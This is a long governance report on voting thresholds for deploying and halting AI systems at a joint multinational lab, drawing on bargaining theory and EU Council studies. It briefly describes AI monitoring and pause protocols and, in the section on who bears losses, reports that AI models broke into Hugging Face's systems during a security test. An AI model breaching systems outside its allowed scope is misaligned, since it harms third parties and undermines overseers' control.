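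That conclusion depends on all the players having the same amount to lose from a breakdown, which would not be true of a lab's member states. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, Merkel and Vanberg (2020) let players talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the risk that the game would end before anyone could propose. If it did, each player received a fixed sum, and these sums added up to less than the amount they were bargaining over. Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns when the fixed sums differed between players, but not when they were equal. The result for unequal sums is more relevant to the lab, because a state with a strong AI industry of its own would have much more left after a failed vote than a state without one.

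States can also conceal what they would get if the talks failed. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyse a game in which each responder alone knows its own payoff from failure. Under unanimity, a responder gains from seeming to have a good alternative to a deal, because others will then offer it more. Delay is more likely under unanimity than under majority rule, except in rather special conditions.

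### The step from eight votes to nine

All these studies compare a simple majority with unanimity, but a lab can also require six, seven or eight votes. The best available guide to these intermediate thresholds is theoretical. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) extends the Baron–Ferejohn game by letting every player announce, before each round, that it will reject any proposal giving it less than some minimum share. The announcement binds with some probability and otherwise fails, as when a government promises its parliament never to accept less and then finds an excuse to back down.

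In a bargaining model with a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which players commit to aggressive demands that sometimes cannot all be met, which delays agreement. The delay gets worse with more players. If agreement needs one fewer vote, the delay disappears, because a player that demands too much can expect the others to leave it out. So for a lab with nine voters, the model implies that decision costs jump when the ninth vote is required, rather than rising steadily with the threshold. Buchanan and Tullock also drew decision costs falling steeply just below unanimity, but they expected them to keep falling as the threshold dropped further.

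The result for eight votes assumes that every state bargains for itself. At that threshold the blocking number, the fewest members who can stop a proposal, is two (in general, N + 1 − D). Two states that always vote together can then hold out just as a single state can under unanimity, because no other members can replace them both. A lab with such a pair has to lower its threshold to seven votes to avoid this problem. The model also leaves out members who would be harmed by a deployment and the failures that come from counting alone, which were already considerable at eight votes in the table.

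### How long the EU Council takes

The Council of the European Union is the nearest thing to a large natural test. Ministers from the member states vote on laws that the European Commission proposes. Depending on the subject, a law needs either unanimity or a qualified majority, which in the 1980s and 1990s was about five-sevenths of the weighted votes. In a lab with nine equal votes, that would be seven.

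Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, examined 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1994. The median wait for a decision was 156 days, and one proposal on value-added tax took almost ten years. After controlling for the policy area, the type of law, the year and the role of the European Parliament, they estimated that proposals needing unanimity waited more than 4.8 times as long as those that a majority could pass. They attribute the delay to winning over reluctant governments with side payments, compromises on other issues and promises about future ones. Their raw data also suggest that majority voting made a decision much more likely during the first 300 days but did not speed up proposals that had waited longer.

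The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub 1999) covers only directives, which tend to be weightier than other EU laws. Between 1974 and 1979, directives open to a qualified majority took 74 per cent less time than those that needed unanimity. After 1979 the difference was only 13 per cent. Golub attributes the change largely to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and fought her partners over the budget. But his measure only marks whether a proposal dates from 1979 or later, so it would also pick up anything else that changed then. Majority voting also slowed down far more than unanimity did, which is odd because a qualified majority could have outvoted Britain. Perhaps ministers were reluctant to use the votes they had. Similarly, a formal threshold of seven does little to speed up a lab's decisions if its members still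 wait for all nine to agree.

A more basic problem is that governments did not assign subjects to the two rules at random. They tend to keep a veto where they expect serious disagreement, and such issues would take longer under any rule. Schulz and König could adjust for broad policy areas but not for how contentious each proposal was. Golub considers the objection that majority voting in the 1970s covered only trivial matters, and replies that other scholars had ranked many proposals of the time as very important. This shows that the Council handled important proposals, but not that they were spread evenly between the two rules.

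One way around this problem is to compare the same subjects before and after their voting rule changes. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, did this for the Lisbon Treaty, which moved a number of subjects from unanimity to qualified majority in December 2009. The median time to a first Council decision on those subjects was 580 days before the change and 596 after it. However, for most of them the treaty also made the European Parliament an equal partner in passing the law, which may have offset any time saved by removing the veto. In agriculture and fisheries, where the Council could already decide by qualified majority and only Parliament's role changed, the median rose from 223 days to more than 540. Only ten proposals concerned subjects where the voting rule changed and Parliament's role did not. Those decided under qualified majority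 went faster, but Häge rightly draws no conclusion from ten cases. He also ran a conventional regression on his data, and it showed a large effect of the voting rule. He suspects that earlier studies reached their results in the same way, by relying on a model to estimate comparisons that hardly ever occurred in the data.

Specialists have also disagreed about method. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) judged four earlier studies unreliable, but still found with a more suitable model that qualified majority voting sped up the most important laws. König (2007), using proposals from 1984 to 1999, also found that qualified majority voting made decisions easier. König (2008) then pointed out that successive analyses of the directives Golub had studied contradicted each other, including on qualified majority voting.

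Unanimity probably slows the Council down. Most of the studies find this, and so do the experiments, which gave every group the same task whichever rule it used. The size of the delay is uncertain. A fair range for decisions under unanimity seems to be from 1.15 times as long, Golub's figure for the period after 1979, to 4.8 times as long, though the upper end may partly reflect harder subjects.

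### What delay costs a frontier lab

A lab should be able to vote on a deployment faster than the EU passes a law, so the ratios are more useful here than the number of days. Suppose a lab takes six weeks to reach a decision that needs seven votes. If requiring unanimity multiplies that time by 1.15, the decision will take about seven weeks, and if it multiplies it by 4.8, about 29 weeks.

A rival that releases a new model every two weeks would release three during the shorter negotiation and fourteen during the longer one. Most of them might be small advances, but a lab that spends half a year on a vote could easily end up arguing about an obsolete system.

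The members lose the benefits of the system while they wait. If it saves lives or money from its first day, every week of haggling costs them a week of that, and they cannot make it up at the end if a better system replaces it on the same date regardless. Say that the delay destroys 2 per cent of the remaining value each week. Six weeks then cost 11 per cent of what the deployment is worth, seven weeks 13 per cent and 29 weeks 44 per cent. So the price of going from seven votes to nine is either 2 or 33 per cent of the system's value, depending on which EU estimate one believes. (Weeks that the lab spends on useful tests are different, since they may improve the decision.)

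A lead over rivals can disappear more suddenly. If the lab is four months ahead, it keeps more than half of its lead after a seven-week negotiation but falls behind after a 29-week one. If its researchers must wait for a vote before using the new system to build the next one, the next one will be late too. Each week of delay harms a state whose companies depend on the lead but hardly affects a state with no AI industry, so the second state is in a strong position to demand concessions.

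A member whose vote is needed may demand something that has nothing to do with AI. Miettinen and Vanberg mention Turkey's president, who publicly raised objections when Finland and Sweden were preparing to join NATO, where every member must consent. Observers took this as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other allies. A member of the lab could similarly ask for a trade deal, a data centre on its territory or support in a border dispute. A state that signs the treaty without knowing whether it will make or receive such concessions can expect its gains and losses from them to partly offset each other. But the time spent negotiating is still lost, and so is some value whenever a concession costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver, as when the lab puts its data centre in a country with expensive electricity.

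These costs change the earlier calculation, in which L was the loss from an unwanted deployment and G the loss from a blocked one. Raising the threshold from D to D + 1 changes the result only if exactly D states vote yes, but it can add bargaining to every proposal, including those that everybody likes. Let q be the chance that exactly D states vote yes, and c the extra decision cost to each member per proposal. The higher threshold is then worth having if

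q × [(N − D) × L − D × G] > N × c.

When an unwanted deployment was ten times as bad as a missed one, unanimity was best for the lab of nine if bargaining costs were ignored. Suppose one proposal in five gets exactly eight votes. Requiring a ninth is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 4 per cent of G to each member's costs. If delay causes a loss of 2 per cent a week, eight votes become better than nine once the ninth adds a little more than two weeks. By comparison, if one proposal in five gets exactly seven votes, requiring an eighth is worthwhile unless it adds about 17 weeks of delay. These figures are invented, but they aren't the only reason for the difference, because requiring an eighth vote protects two dissenters and requiring a ninth protects only one.

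A lab that wants a very high threshold anyway can try to reduce the bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock observed that people haggle less when less is at stake in each decision, which is why buyers and sellers in a competitive market hardly haggle. The lab could deploy a system in stages, first to a few hospitals and then more widely, so that no single vote is worth holding up for long, although this would require more votes. It could also write the division of revenue and computing capacity into the treaty. The players in the experiments bargained only over their shares, so a fixed formula would have removed their reason to bargain. States would still have to settle any disagreement about whether a system is safe.

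## Why can the best threshold for halting differ from the best threshold for deploying?

Members go without a useful system while they bargain over deploying it, but once it is deployed, it keeps running while they bargain over halting it. A state that fears the system therefore gains from slow voting before deployment and loses from it afterwards.

Chapter 17, *The Orthodox Model of Majority Rule*, of Buchanan and Tullock's book makes a distinction that is directly relevant to halting, though they did not write about that subject.

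### Acting and blocking

Buchanan and Tullock argue that stopping a group from acting is different from acting in its name. They are answering critics who say that supermajority rules let a minority rule, because 26 people out of 100 can defeat a measure that needs 75 votes. In their example, 100 people on a hayride come to a fork in the road, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If the choice needs 75 votes, the wagon waits until the riders reach a compromise. If any 27 riders can choose the road, the wagon goes right at once. The 26 have hardly won under the 75-vote rule, because they don't get to go left either, and they bear the cost of inaction along with everyone else.

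Buchanan and Tullock separate the power to impose external costs on others from the power to stop others imposing them. They do so because, if blocking counted as ruling, a jury that had to be unanimous would be the same as a jury on which any one member could convict or acquit, and their model puts these rules at opposite ends of the range. In a town where road repairs need a two-thirds vote, two-thirds of the voters can tax the rest or leave the rest's roads in disrepair. A third of the voters plus one can defeat a repair project, but this only spares people the tax.

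The number of members it takes to block a proposal follows from the threshold. Suppose that B of the N members refuse to support it. That leaves at most N − B votes in favour, and the proposal fails if this is less than D. The smallest whole number for which that is true is

B = N + 1 − D.

Buchanan and Tullock give the formula in percentages. If 40 per cent of voters can act, it takes 61 per cent to block. In the lab of nine, three states can block a decision that needs seven votes, and one can block a decision that needs nine. A simple majority of five is the only threshold at which acting and blocking take the same number of states. Buchanan and Tullock suspect that political scientists had neglected the distinction because they thought too much about simple majorities, where acting and blocking take almost the same number of votes.

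Whether blocking can harm anyone is more doubtful. The economist Holcombe holds that when high bargaining costs prevent a worthwhile exchange, nobody bears a cost, because the status quo continues. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) instead counts forgone benefits as a cost of inaction. Buchanan and Tullock can be cited for both views. *The Rule of Unanimity* counts forgone benefits as an external cost, but in their road-repair example, a neglected road is an external cost only if a ruling coalition leaves it out of the plan, not if a minority blocks the plan.

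In a note to chapter 17, Buchanan and Tullock also concede that people who irrationally refuse a bargain that would benefit them might be said to impose external costs on others, but they thought this rarely mattered. If a project would benefit all 100 voters, needs two-thirds of their votes and has 66 in favour, it fails only if all the other 34 are irrational. In a lab that requires all nine votes, one irrational government can block such a project.

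### When the system is already running

Before a deployment, the status quo is a world without the system. A state that blocks the deployment arguably imposes nothing on anybody, though Rae would object that those who wanted the system lose by its absence. After the deployment, the status quo is a running system. If the treaty requires seven votes for every decision, including a halt, three states can keep the system running against the wishes of the other six. Those three take no new action, but the six remain exposed to whatever the system does.

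States vote on a deployment with what they know at the time. One of them may vote for a system in March and discover in June that criminals are using it to rob its banks. If the vote to halt the system then fails, that state goes on bearing losses it cannot stop. A defender of chapter 17 could answer that any such harm comes from the original decision to deploy, which passed under rules that all nine states had accepted. Buchanan and Tullock do argue that where change needs a supermajority, the established order rules, rather than the minority that happens to benefit from it. But the state's losses are just as large whether one blames the vote in March or the failed vote in June.

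So a halt is a new decision with its own two cost curves. The external cost is the loss a member expects from halts that it opposes. If any one state could order a halt, a state that barely used the system would weigh its own fears against only its small share of the total loss. It would order halts too readily, much as the resident in the earlier example ordered too many repairs to his own street. A state whose companies compete with the system's users might order a halt for that reason alone. Hospitals elsewhere would then lose the software that reads their scans. The external cost falls as the threshold rises, and it reaches zero at unanimity, where any state that relies on the system can block a halt.

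The decision cost includes any losses that occur while the members negotiate. Meetings and concessions need not be more burdensome for a halt than for a deployment, but delay can be far more harmful if the system is doing damage in the meantime. Delay also puts different states under pressure. The states that want the system lose something every week that a deployment is delayed, so the objectors can wait. During talks about a halt, the states that want the system still have it, so they can hold out with little loss and demand large concessions for their votes.

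### If a halt simply undid a deployment

Suppose for the moment that a halt puts every state back where it would have been without the system. As before, an unwanted deployment costs a state L, and going without a deployment it wanted costs a state G. A state that fails to get a halt is then stuck with an unwanted system and loses L, while a state that suffers a halt it opposed loses G. The two losses change places in the earlier formula, and raising the halting threshold from D to D + 1 is worthwhile as long as

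(N − D) × G > D × L.

If L and G are equal, both decisions should need five votes. If L is three times G, the best thresholds are seven votes for deploying and three for halting, and if L is ten times G, they are nine and one. In each case, the number of states that can halt the system equals the number that could have blocked its deployment. This holds for any ratio of L to G, except where two thresholds are equally good.

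So even if the two decisions differ only in direction, using one threshold for both is right only when neither loss is more than a quarter larger than the other. The formula again leaves out bargaining, and it assumes that a halt returns things to how they were before deployment, which it seldom does.

### An illustrative calculation

The following example brings bargaining back in. Its figures are invented and serve only as an illustration. Nine members vote on a proposal, revise it if it fails, and vote again until it passes. In every round, each member accepts with probability 0.7, independently of the others and of earlier rounds. L now stands for the loss to a member when any decision passes against its wishes, whether to deploy or to halt, and c for what each round costs a member. A member choosing the threshold in advance wants to minimise

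L × (chance of opposing the version that passes) + c × (average number of rounds).

Both quantities come from the binomial distribution. With a threshold of seven, a round produces enough acceptances 46.3 per cent of the time, so agreement takes 1 / 0.463, or 2.16, rounds on average. The version that passes has seven, eight or nine supporters, and any given member opposes it 16.5 per cent of the time. The last three columns show the total cost for three pairs of L and c.

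| Votes needed | Average rounds | Chance of being opposed | L = 100, c = 5 | L = 20, c = 5 | L = 20, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 26.8% | 32.4 | 10.9 | 27.6 |
| 6 | 1.37 | 22.7% | 29.5 | 11.4 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 2.16 | 16.5% | 27.4 | 14.1 | 46.5 |
| 8 | 5.10 | 8.8% | 34.3 | 27.3 | 103.8 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 0 | 123.9 | 123.9 | 495.6 |

The first pair could describe a deployment that would seriously harm an unwilling member, and the best threshold is seven. The second could describe halting the same system, if an unwanted halt means a loss of only 20 for a member because the lab can switch the system on again, and the best threshold is five. Members are just as likely to accept either proposal, and the decision cost of a round is the same, so the thresholds differ only because an unwanted halt harms a member less than an unwanted deployment.

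The best threshold depends only on the ratio of L to c. It rises to five votes when L is about 3.9 times c, to six at 6.3, to seven at 12.9, to eight at 38 and to nine at 223. Unanimity is best only at such a high ratio because the last vote takes so long to get. If a round takes a week, seven votes take about two weeks on average, eight take about five weeks, and nine take nearly six months.

A high cost per round favours low thresholds. When L and c are both 20, the best threshold is a single vote, but only by a small margin. The total is 26.0 at one, two or three votes, 26.3 at four and 27.6 at five. Nine in ten proposals get at least five votes in the first round, so a threshold below five saves little time, but raising it from five to eight nearly quadruples the total. A high threshold is therefore a serious mistake for an urgent halt, while the choice among low ones can depend on considerations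 the example leaves out. One is the unilateralist's curse in its blocking form, since a threshold of one would let the most pessimistic state switch off every useful system. Requiring four votes guards against that and adds about 1 per cent to the total.

These results depend on the shapes of the cost curves. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) explains that Buchanan and Tullock's main construction guarantees a single best threshold between the extremes, but that with other shapes the total can be lowest at an extreme or at several thresholds. In the example, each added vote reduces the chance of being opposed more than the previous one did, by 4 percentage points from five votes to six and by 9 from eight to nine. There is still a single best threshold because the number of rounds grows even faster. If each added vote instead raised decision costs by the same amount,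 perhaps because an official had to telephone one government after another, the best threshold would always be one or nine. It would be nine if that amount were less than about 4 per cent of L, and one otherwise.

The best rule also depends heavily on how likely members are to accept a proposal. If each member accepts 90 per cent of the time, unanimity becomes the best rule once L is 23 times c, instead of 223 times. Clear evidence of danger could make members this likely to accept a halt, but they have to set the threshold before they know how clear the evidence will be. The example is also too optimistic about revised proposals, because a state that depends on a system to run its power grid may refuse every version of a halt. Under unanimity, the talks would then never end.

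### How much a mistaken halt costs

The assumption that L is smaller for a halt depends on the lab being able to restart the system. If a system is worth 1 a day to a state, a mistaken halt of three weeks loses the state about 21, even if the system would be worth thousands over its lifetime. A mistaken deployment can do damage that outlasts the system. Halting also gives the lab time to learn more, a benefit not counted in the example.

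Restarting can be slow and expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It had already stopped some of its research computing and was checking each piece of work before letting it resume. Some work resumed under new controls, some needed changes first, and many pieces were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI gives no figure but reports "great cost and delays to frontier research".

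For a joint lab, L should therefore include the cost of showing that the system is safe enough to resume. A halt that ends automatically after a week burdens an unwilling member much less than one that lasts until the lab has rebuilt its computer network, so it can reasonably require fewer votes.

The lab can also reduce L by stopping only part of what a system does. OpenAI at first stopped its frontier models only in research runs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and fairly soon restored a more restricted way to run code. When it moved work to more secure computers, it prioritized safety research. The members of a joint lab could require fewer votes to cut a system off from the internet than to shut it down. If an unwilling member would lose 100 from a full shutdown and 20 from a restriction, and each round costs 5, the best thresholds in the example are seven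 votes for shutdown and five for the restriction.

### Harm that grows during the debate

Each round in the example costs the same. In reality the harm from a running system may grow from week to week, as more criminals learn to use it or as it gains access to more computers. Suppose that each round costs g times as much as the one before, and let s be the chance that a round ends in agreement. The average cost of the talks is then

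c / (1 − g × (1 − s)),

as long as g × (1 − s) is less than 1. Otherwise the average has no upper limit.

| Votes needed | Harm per round stays the same | Harm per round grows by half | Harm per round doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1c | 1.2c | 1.2c |
| 6 | 1.4c | 1.7c | 2.2c |
| 7 | 2.2c | 5.1c | no limit |
| 8 | 5.1c | no limit | no limit |
| 9 | 24.8c | no limit | no limit |

With a threshold of seven, 54 per cent of rounds fail. If the harm doubles each time, every further round is 54 per cent as likely to happen as the one before but twice as damaging, so it adds more to the average harm than the one before, and the average has no upper limit. Real harm eventually stops growing, so in practice a few long disputes would continue until the harm could grow no further, and they would account for most of the cost of the rule. The cost of a threshold of five would still be only a little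 higher than when the harm is constant.

Delaying a deployment rarely has this effect. At worst, the members lose everything the deployment was worth to them, whereas a system left running can do damage many times greater than its value. A lab that requires seven votes to deploy a fast-spreading system may therefore need to set the threshold for halting it at five or fewer, even if the two decisions would do equal harm to unwilling members.

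Some harms grow too fast for a group to vote on whether to halt. OpenAI says its new monitoring system sends the most urgent alerts to its safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause doesn't require a majority, and the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

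Nine governments, some of them half a world apart, could hardly meet within 30 minutes, so a joint lab would probably have to let its staff order the first pause and have the members vote only on whether to extend it. A system that is already off does no further harm while the members argue, so a fast vote matters less for safety. The main loss from each round is then the system's benefits, as it is when the members vote on a deployment.

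### Who bears the loss

Halting mainly hurts the people who use the system, while leaving it running may hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test at OpenAI, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Outsiders have no vote on a halt, so members who consider only their own losses will tend to make halting too difficult. Suppose a member loses 20 from an unwanted halt and 1 from each round of talks, and that during each round the system does another 4 of damage, per member, to the rest of the world. Members who count only their own losses weigh 20 against 1 and choose a threshold of seven. If they also counted the damage to outsiders, they would weigh 20 against 5, and the best threshold would be five.

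Outsiders can also lose from a halt. If clinics in poor countries rely on a medical system, the members will underestimate the harm of switching it off and may set the threshold too low. It is hard to say in general which mistake is worse. A system that finds weaknesses in software probably endangers more outsiders than it serves, while a system that reads X-rays seems more likely to serve more outsiders than it endangers.

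The losses may fall unevenly among the members too. If two neighbouring states bear nearly all the danger from a system, they can be sure of halting it only if two votes are enough. If instead two states depend on the system far more than the rest, they can be sure of keeping it only if a halt needs at least eight votes, because two states can then block a halt. No single threshold gives both pairs that assurance. At the constitutional stage a state does not know which pair it might belong to, so it should ask which position would be worse and how likely it is to end up there. Compensation helps the second pair more than the first, because the other seven states could pay for a replacement system, whereas the danger to the first pair may include deaths.

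### When halting should need more votes

Some systems are more dangerous to switch off than to leave on. Suppose a system balances supply and demand on the electricity grids of several members, and a few states have found a fault that might let an attacker cause local power cuts. A sudden halt could cause much larger power cuts, and restarting the system would not reverse any deaths they caused. If an unwanted halt costs a member 500 and each round of talks costs 5, the ratio is 100 and the best halting threshold is eight, one more than the best threshold for deployment in the example.

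This reliance builds up over time. A system's few users may still remember how to manage without it in the first month, but after five years the staff who ran the old equipment may have retired. The best halting threshold could therefore rise over a system's life even if the danger stays the same. The members can slow this rise by requiring critical services to keep a working substitute, which costs money every year but keeps L low enough for a halt to remain practical.

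The other main exception is a halt that lets a rival overtake. The AI company Anthropic gave this reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic had earlier promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new version, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the change to February 2026 and describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause training if models became too powerful for the company to control.

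A rival's progress makes a halt less useful, because the rival's system replaces the lab's and the danger from frontier AI continues. A halt also does more harm to the lab's members, who lose their lead. The argument deserves some suspicion when it comes from a company that would lose money by pausing, and Anthropic says that the situation it described had not yet arisen. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and a joint lab with a strong competitor would face the same problem.

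Competition from other labs is a much stronger reason to raise the threshold for halting a training run than for switching off a system that is already doing damage. If a deployed system is helping criminals rob banks, switching it off stops those robberies even if a competitor keeps advancing. Halting a training run prevents only future harm, some of which the competitor may cause anyway.

The best threshold for halting also depends on how long the halt lasts. A lab that is four months ahead loses about an eighth of its lead in two weeks and all of it in four months. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors after it found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The decision shows that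 competition doesn't always rule out a short pause, though it doesn't show how far a longer one would have set the company back. The members could therefore require five votes for a two-week pause in training and seven or eight to extend it.

A lab's members would have less need for a higher threshold for halting if their rivals stopped too. In June 2026, four months after changing its policy, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. This is compatible with the policy change because a pause that every leading developer observes leaves their relative positions unchanged. A member who opposed halting would lose the system's benefits during the pause, though the lab would keep its lead. But the members could rely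 on this only if they could check that their rivals had stopped, which is difficult because of the vast computing infrastructure behind frontier AI.

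## How does the chance to learn more before acting change the thresholds?

Delay can have benefits, though this report has so far treated it almost entirely as a cost. A lab that waits can run tests, and the results may change its decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from being able to decide later with better information, which is largest when the decision can't be undone.

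### Deploying now or waiting for a test

Suppose the lab is about to release a system for anyone to download and could never recall it afterwards. There is an 80 per cent chance that the system is sound and worth 10 to each member, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a fault that would cost each member 10. Deploying today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. If the lab first runs a test that always finds the fault, it will deploy only if the system is sound, so testing first is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, before counting the cost of delay. The option value is the difference, 2, and the lab should wait if the delay costs each member less than that. With benefits shrinking by 2 per cent a week, as in the earlier example of bargaining over a deployment, the test is worth running if it takes no more than 14 weeks.

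If the fault would cause a loss of 30 instead of 10, the lab should be willing to wait 68 weeks. With the original figures, a test that misses half of all faults would justify a delay of only six weeks. If the lab could instead switch off a faulty system after each member had lost only 1, deploying at once would be worth 7.8. Even a perfect test would then justify only about a week's delay, because running the system would reveal the fault with little loss.

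The option to wait never hurts someone who decides alone, since they can always ignore it, but it can hurt a group that votes, because the value of waiting to each member depends on how the others will vote later.

### Why the option to wait favours a supermajority

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that can carry out an irreversible project now or wait one period and vote again. In each period the project costs every member c and brings each member either 1 or nothing, with equal probability. Members know from the start whether they would benefit in the first period, but learn whether they would benefit in the second only when it begins. Gains are independent across members and periods.

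Let V be 1 for a state that would benefit in the first period and 0 for one that would not. Deploying at once gives the state V − c in the first period and ½ − c, on average, in the second. If the lab waits, the state gets nothing in the first period, and its prospects in the second depend on the threshold. Let a be the chance that its own vote will then be decisive, and b the chance that the others will have enough votes without it. A state with the decisive vote uses it to deploy only if it benefits, which happens half the time and is worth 1 − c. So it votes to deploy at once if

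V + ½ − 2c ≥ ½ × a × (1 − c) + b × (½ − c).

For a lab of nine, a is 27 per cent and b is 36 per cent when a decision needs five votes. When it needs six, a falls to 22 per cent and b to 14 per cent. The table gives both sides of the formula for two states in which the vote is difficult.

| State | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting, five votes needed | Value of waiting, six votes needed |
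|---|---|---|---|
| Would not benefit yet from a cheap system (c = 0.15) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Would benefit now from an expensive system (c = 0.78) | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

With a threshold of five, a state that would not benefit yet from the cheap system votes no, because the system has a good chance of passing next time, when the state may benefit. With a threshold of six, the system is much less likely to pass next time, so the state votes yes now. States that would benefit immediately vote yes in either case. Raising the threshold to six therefore takes the system from an even chance of passing at the first vote to approval by all nine states.

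The effect is the opposite for the expensive system. A state that would benefit from it in the first period expects to lose over the two periods together. But if five votes are enough, the others may well deploy it in the second period anyway, perhaps when this state no longer benefits, so the state votes yes to get at least the first period's gain. If six votes are needed, deployment in the second period is unlikely enough that the state votes no.

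These two effects explain why the best rule is a supermajority. If the members had to decide at the first vote, and every value of c between 0 and 1 were equally likely, a simple majority would be best. When they can wait, a simple majority is worse than any higher threshold, even unanimity. The best threshold is between about 64 and 67 per cent of the votes, subject to rounding, or six votes in a lab with nine members.

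Messner and Polborn also find that in groups of more than five, members do worse on average with the option to wait than without it, even if they choose the best threshold. The projects that fail the first vote tend to be the worse ones, and some of them pass the second. A group can avoid this by requiring more votes to approve a project the second time than the first. Messner and Polborn doubt this is usually practical, because it is hard to say objectively whether a proposal is new. A lab would have this problem, since its engineers could retrain a rejected system slightly and rename it.

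Making the project partly reversible barely changes the result. For larger groups, the best threshold is still between 64 and 75 per cent when members have up to a 50 per cent chance of being able to undo the project at no cost. However, ending a project in the model takes as many votes as starting one, so the model can't show whether a lab should make halting easier than deploying.

The case for a supermajority also weakens if members know their future interests. A state whose pharmaceutical industry will suffer from a medical system this year can expect the same next year. The more stable such interests are, the closer the best threshold comes to a simple majority. Members in this model also learn who gains from a project, whereas a safety test may give all nine states the same information.

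### One impatient member

Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, examine a group that has to choose between two options while evidence about them keeps arriving. All members see the same evidence, but they differ in which option they lean towards and in how patient they are. Each can vote for either option or abstain, and the discussion ends when one option has enough votes.

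Under majority rule, a single very impatient member can end the discussion almost immediately. Suppose that four of the nine states lean towards deploying a system, four lean towards abandoning it for good, and the ninth has an election coming and will back whichever option the latest evidence favours. The four that lean towards deploying may prefer to see more tests. But if the next result is slightly unfavourable, the ninth state could give their opponents the fifth vote they need to abandon the system. So they vote to deploy while they can, and their opponents have the same reason to hurry.

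A threshold of six removes the danger in this example, because neither side can win by adding only the ninth state. A very patient state can keep the discussion going indefinitely only if the rule is unanimity. But Chan and Suen find that a supermajority rule tends to make groups deliberate for too long, and that if members differed only in their patience or only in their preferences, most of them would prefer majority rule.

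The rush also depends on both decisions being final. If the lab can reconsider a system it has turned down, the system's supporters lose much less when a vote fails, so they can wait for the tests. The treaty could reduce the rush by treating a failed vote as a postponement, though Messner and Polborn's warning about repeated votes would then apply.

### Settling for too little

A majority may also stop waiting because its members fear being left out of a later agreement. The economists Eraslan and Merlo published this theory in 2002, and *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) tested it in a laboratory.

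Three people can divide $24 now or wait. Each time they fail to agree, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending, in which case they get nothing. Otherwise the next sum is either $24 or $48, with equal chances. A group that holds out for $48 gets $32 on average, so it should wait.

Under unanimity, the group waits. Each player's share of the $32 averages $10.67, and a proposer who wanted to settle now would have to offer both of the others that much, leaving himself only $2.67. He therefore prefers to wait too. Under majority rule, he needs just one partner. If everyone expects groups to settle at the first opportunity, waiting is worth only $9.60 to each player. The proposer can offer one partner that amount and keep $14.40, so the two settle. The third player gets nothing, and the group gives up an expected $8.

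This is because a winning coalition shares the whole of today's sum, while its members can expect only their average share of a later one. If nine people at a lab played the same game and five votes were enough to settle, they would wait only if waiting were worth more than 1.8 times as much as settling now. The figure falls to about 1.3 if seven votes are needed and 1.1 if eight are. Only a rule requiring all nine votes makes the group wait whenever waiting is better for the members as a whole.

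In the experiment, 288 students in California each played twelve games in groups of three, under either majority rule or unanimity. The players could exchange messages, and the proposer could delay instead of making an offer. Some groups played the game just described. For others, the possible later sum was $96 instead of $48, which made waiting worth $64. The table shows how often the groups passed up $24 and how much they earned in total.

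| Possible later sums | Rule | Share of $24 rounds that ended without a deal | Average earnings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 or $48 | Majority | 54% | $26.50 |
| $24 or $48 | Unanimity | 80% | $26.13 |
| $24 or $96 | Majority | 73% | $47.13 |
| $24 or $96 | Unanimity | 95% | $56.25 |

When the larger sum was $96, groups that needed unanimity earned 19 per cent more than groups under majority rule. In theory, every group should have waited in that case under either rule, and Agranov and colleagues think that players under majority rule settled early because they disliked the risk of exclusion. When the larger sum was $48, groups that needed unanimity earned no more than the others. They waited more often, but 30 per cent of them ended with nothing, compared with 15 per cent under majority rule. Agranov and colleagues attribute part of this difference to bad luck.

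Much of the waiting under unanimity came from vetoes. When waiting could raise the sum to $96, players under majority rule accepted 97 per cent of offers to split the $24 equally among all three, while groups under unanimity accepted only 35 per cent. When the sum was always $24, nearly every such offer passed under both rules, so the players with vetoes were refusing in order to wait, not because they thought an equal split unfair. In about three-quarters of the cases where a group under unanimity turned down the $24 with $96 in prospect, a single vote made the difference. The same power to refuse was wasteful in the earlier experiments, where waiting could only shrink the sum.

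In the experiment in Caltech's *Decision by Committee*, players stayed together for only one game and then moved to new, anonymous groups. The paper presents the experiment as a guide to standing committees, whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The states in a lab would remember for years who had left them out of a deal. That could make majorities more careful about excluding anyone, and unanimity would then have less of an advantage than it had in the experiment.

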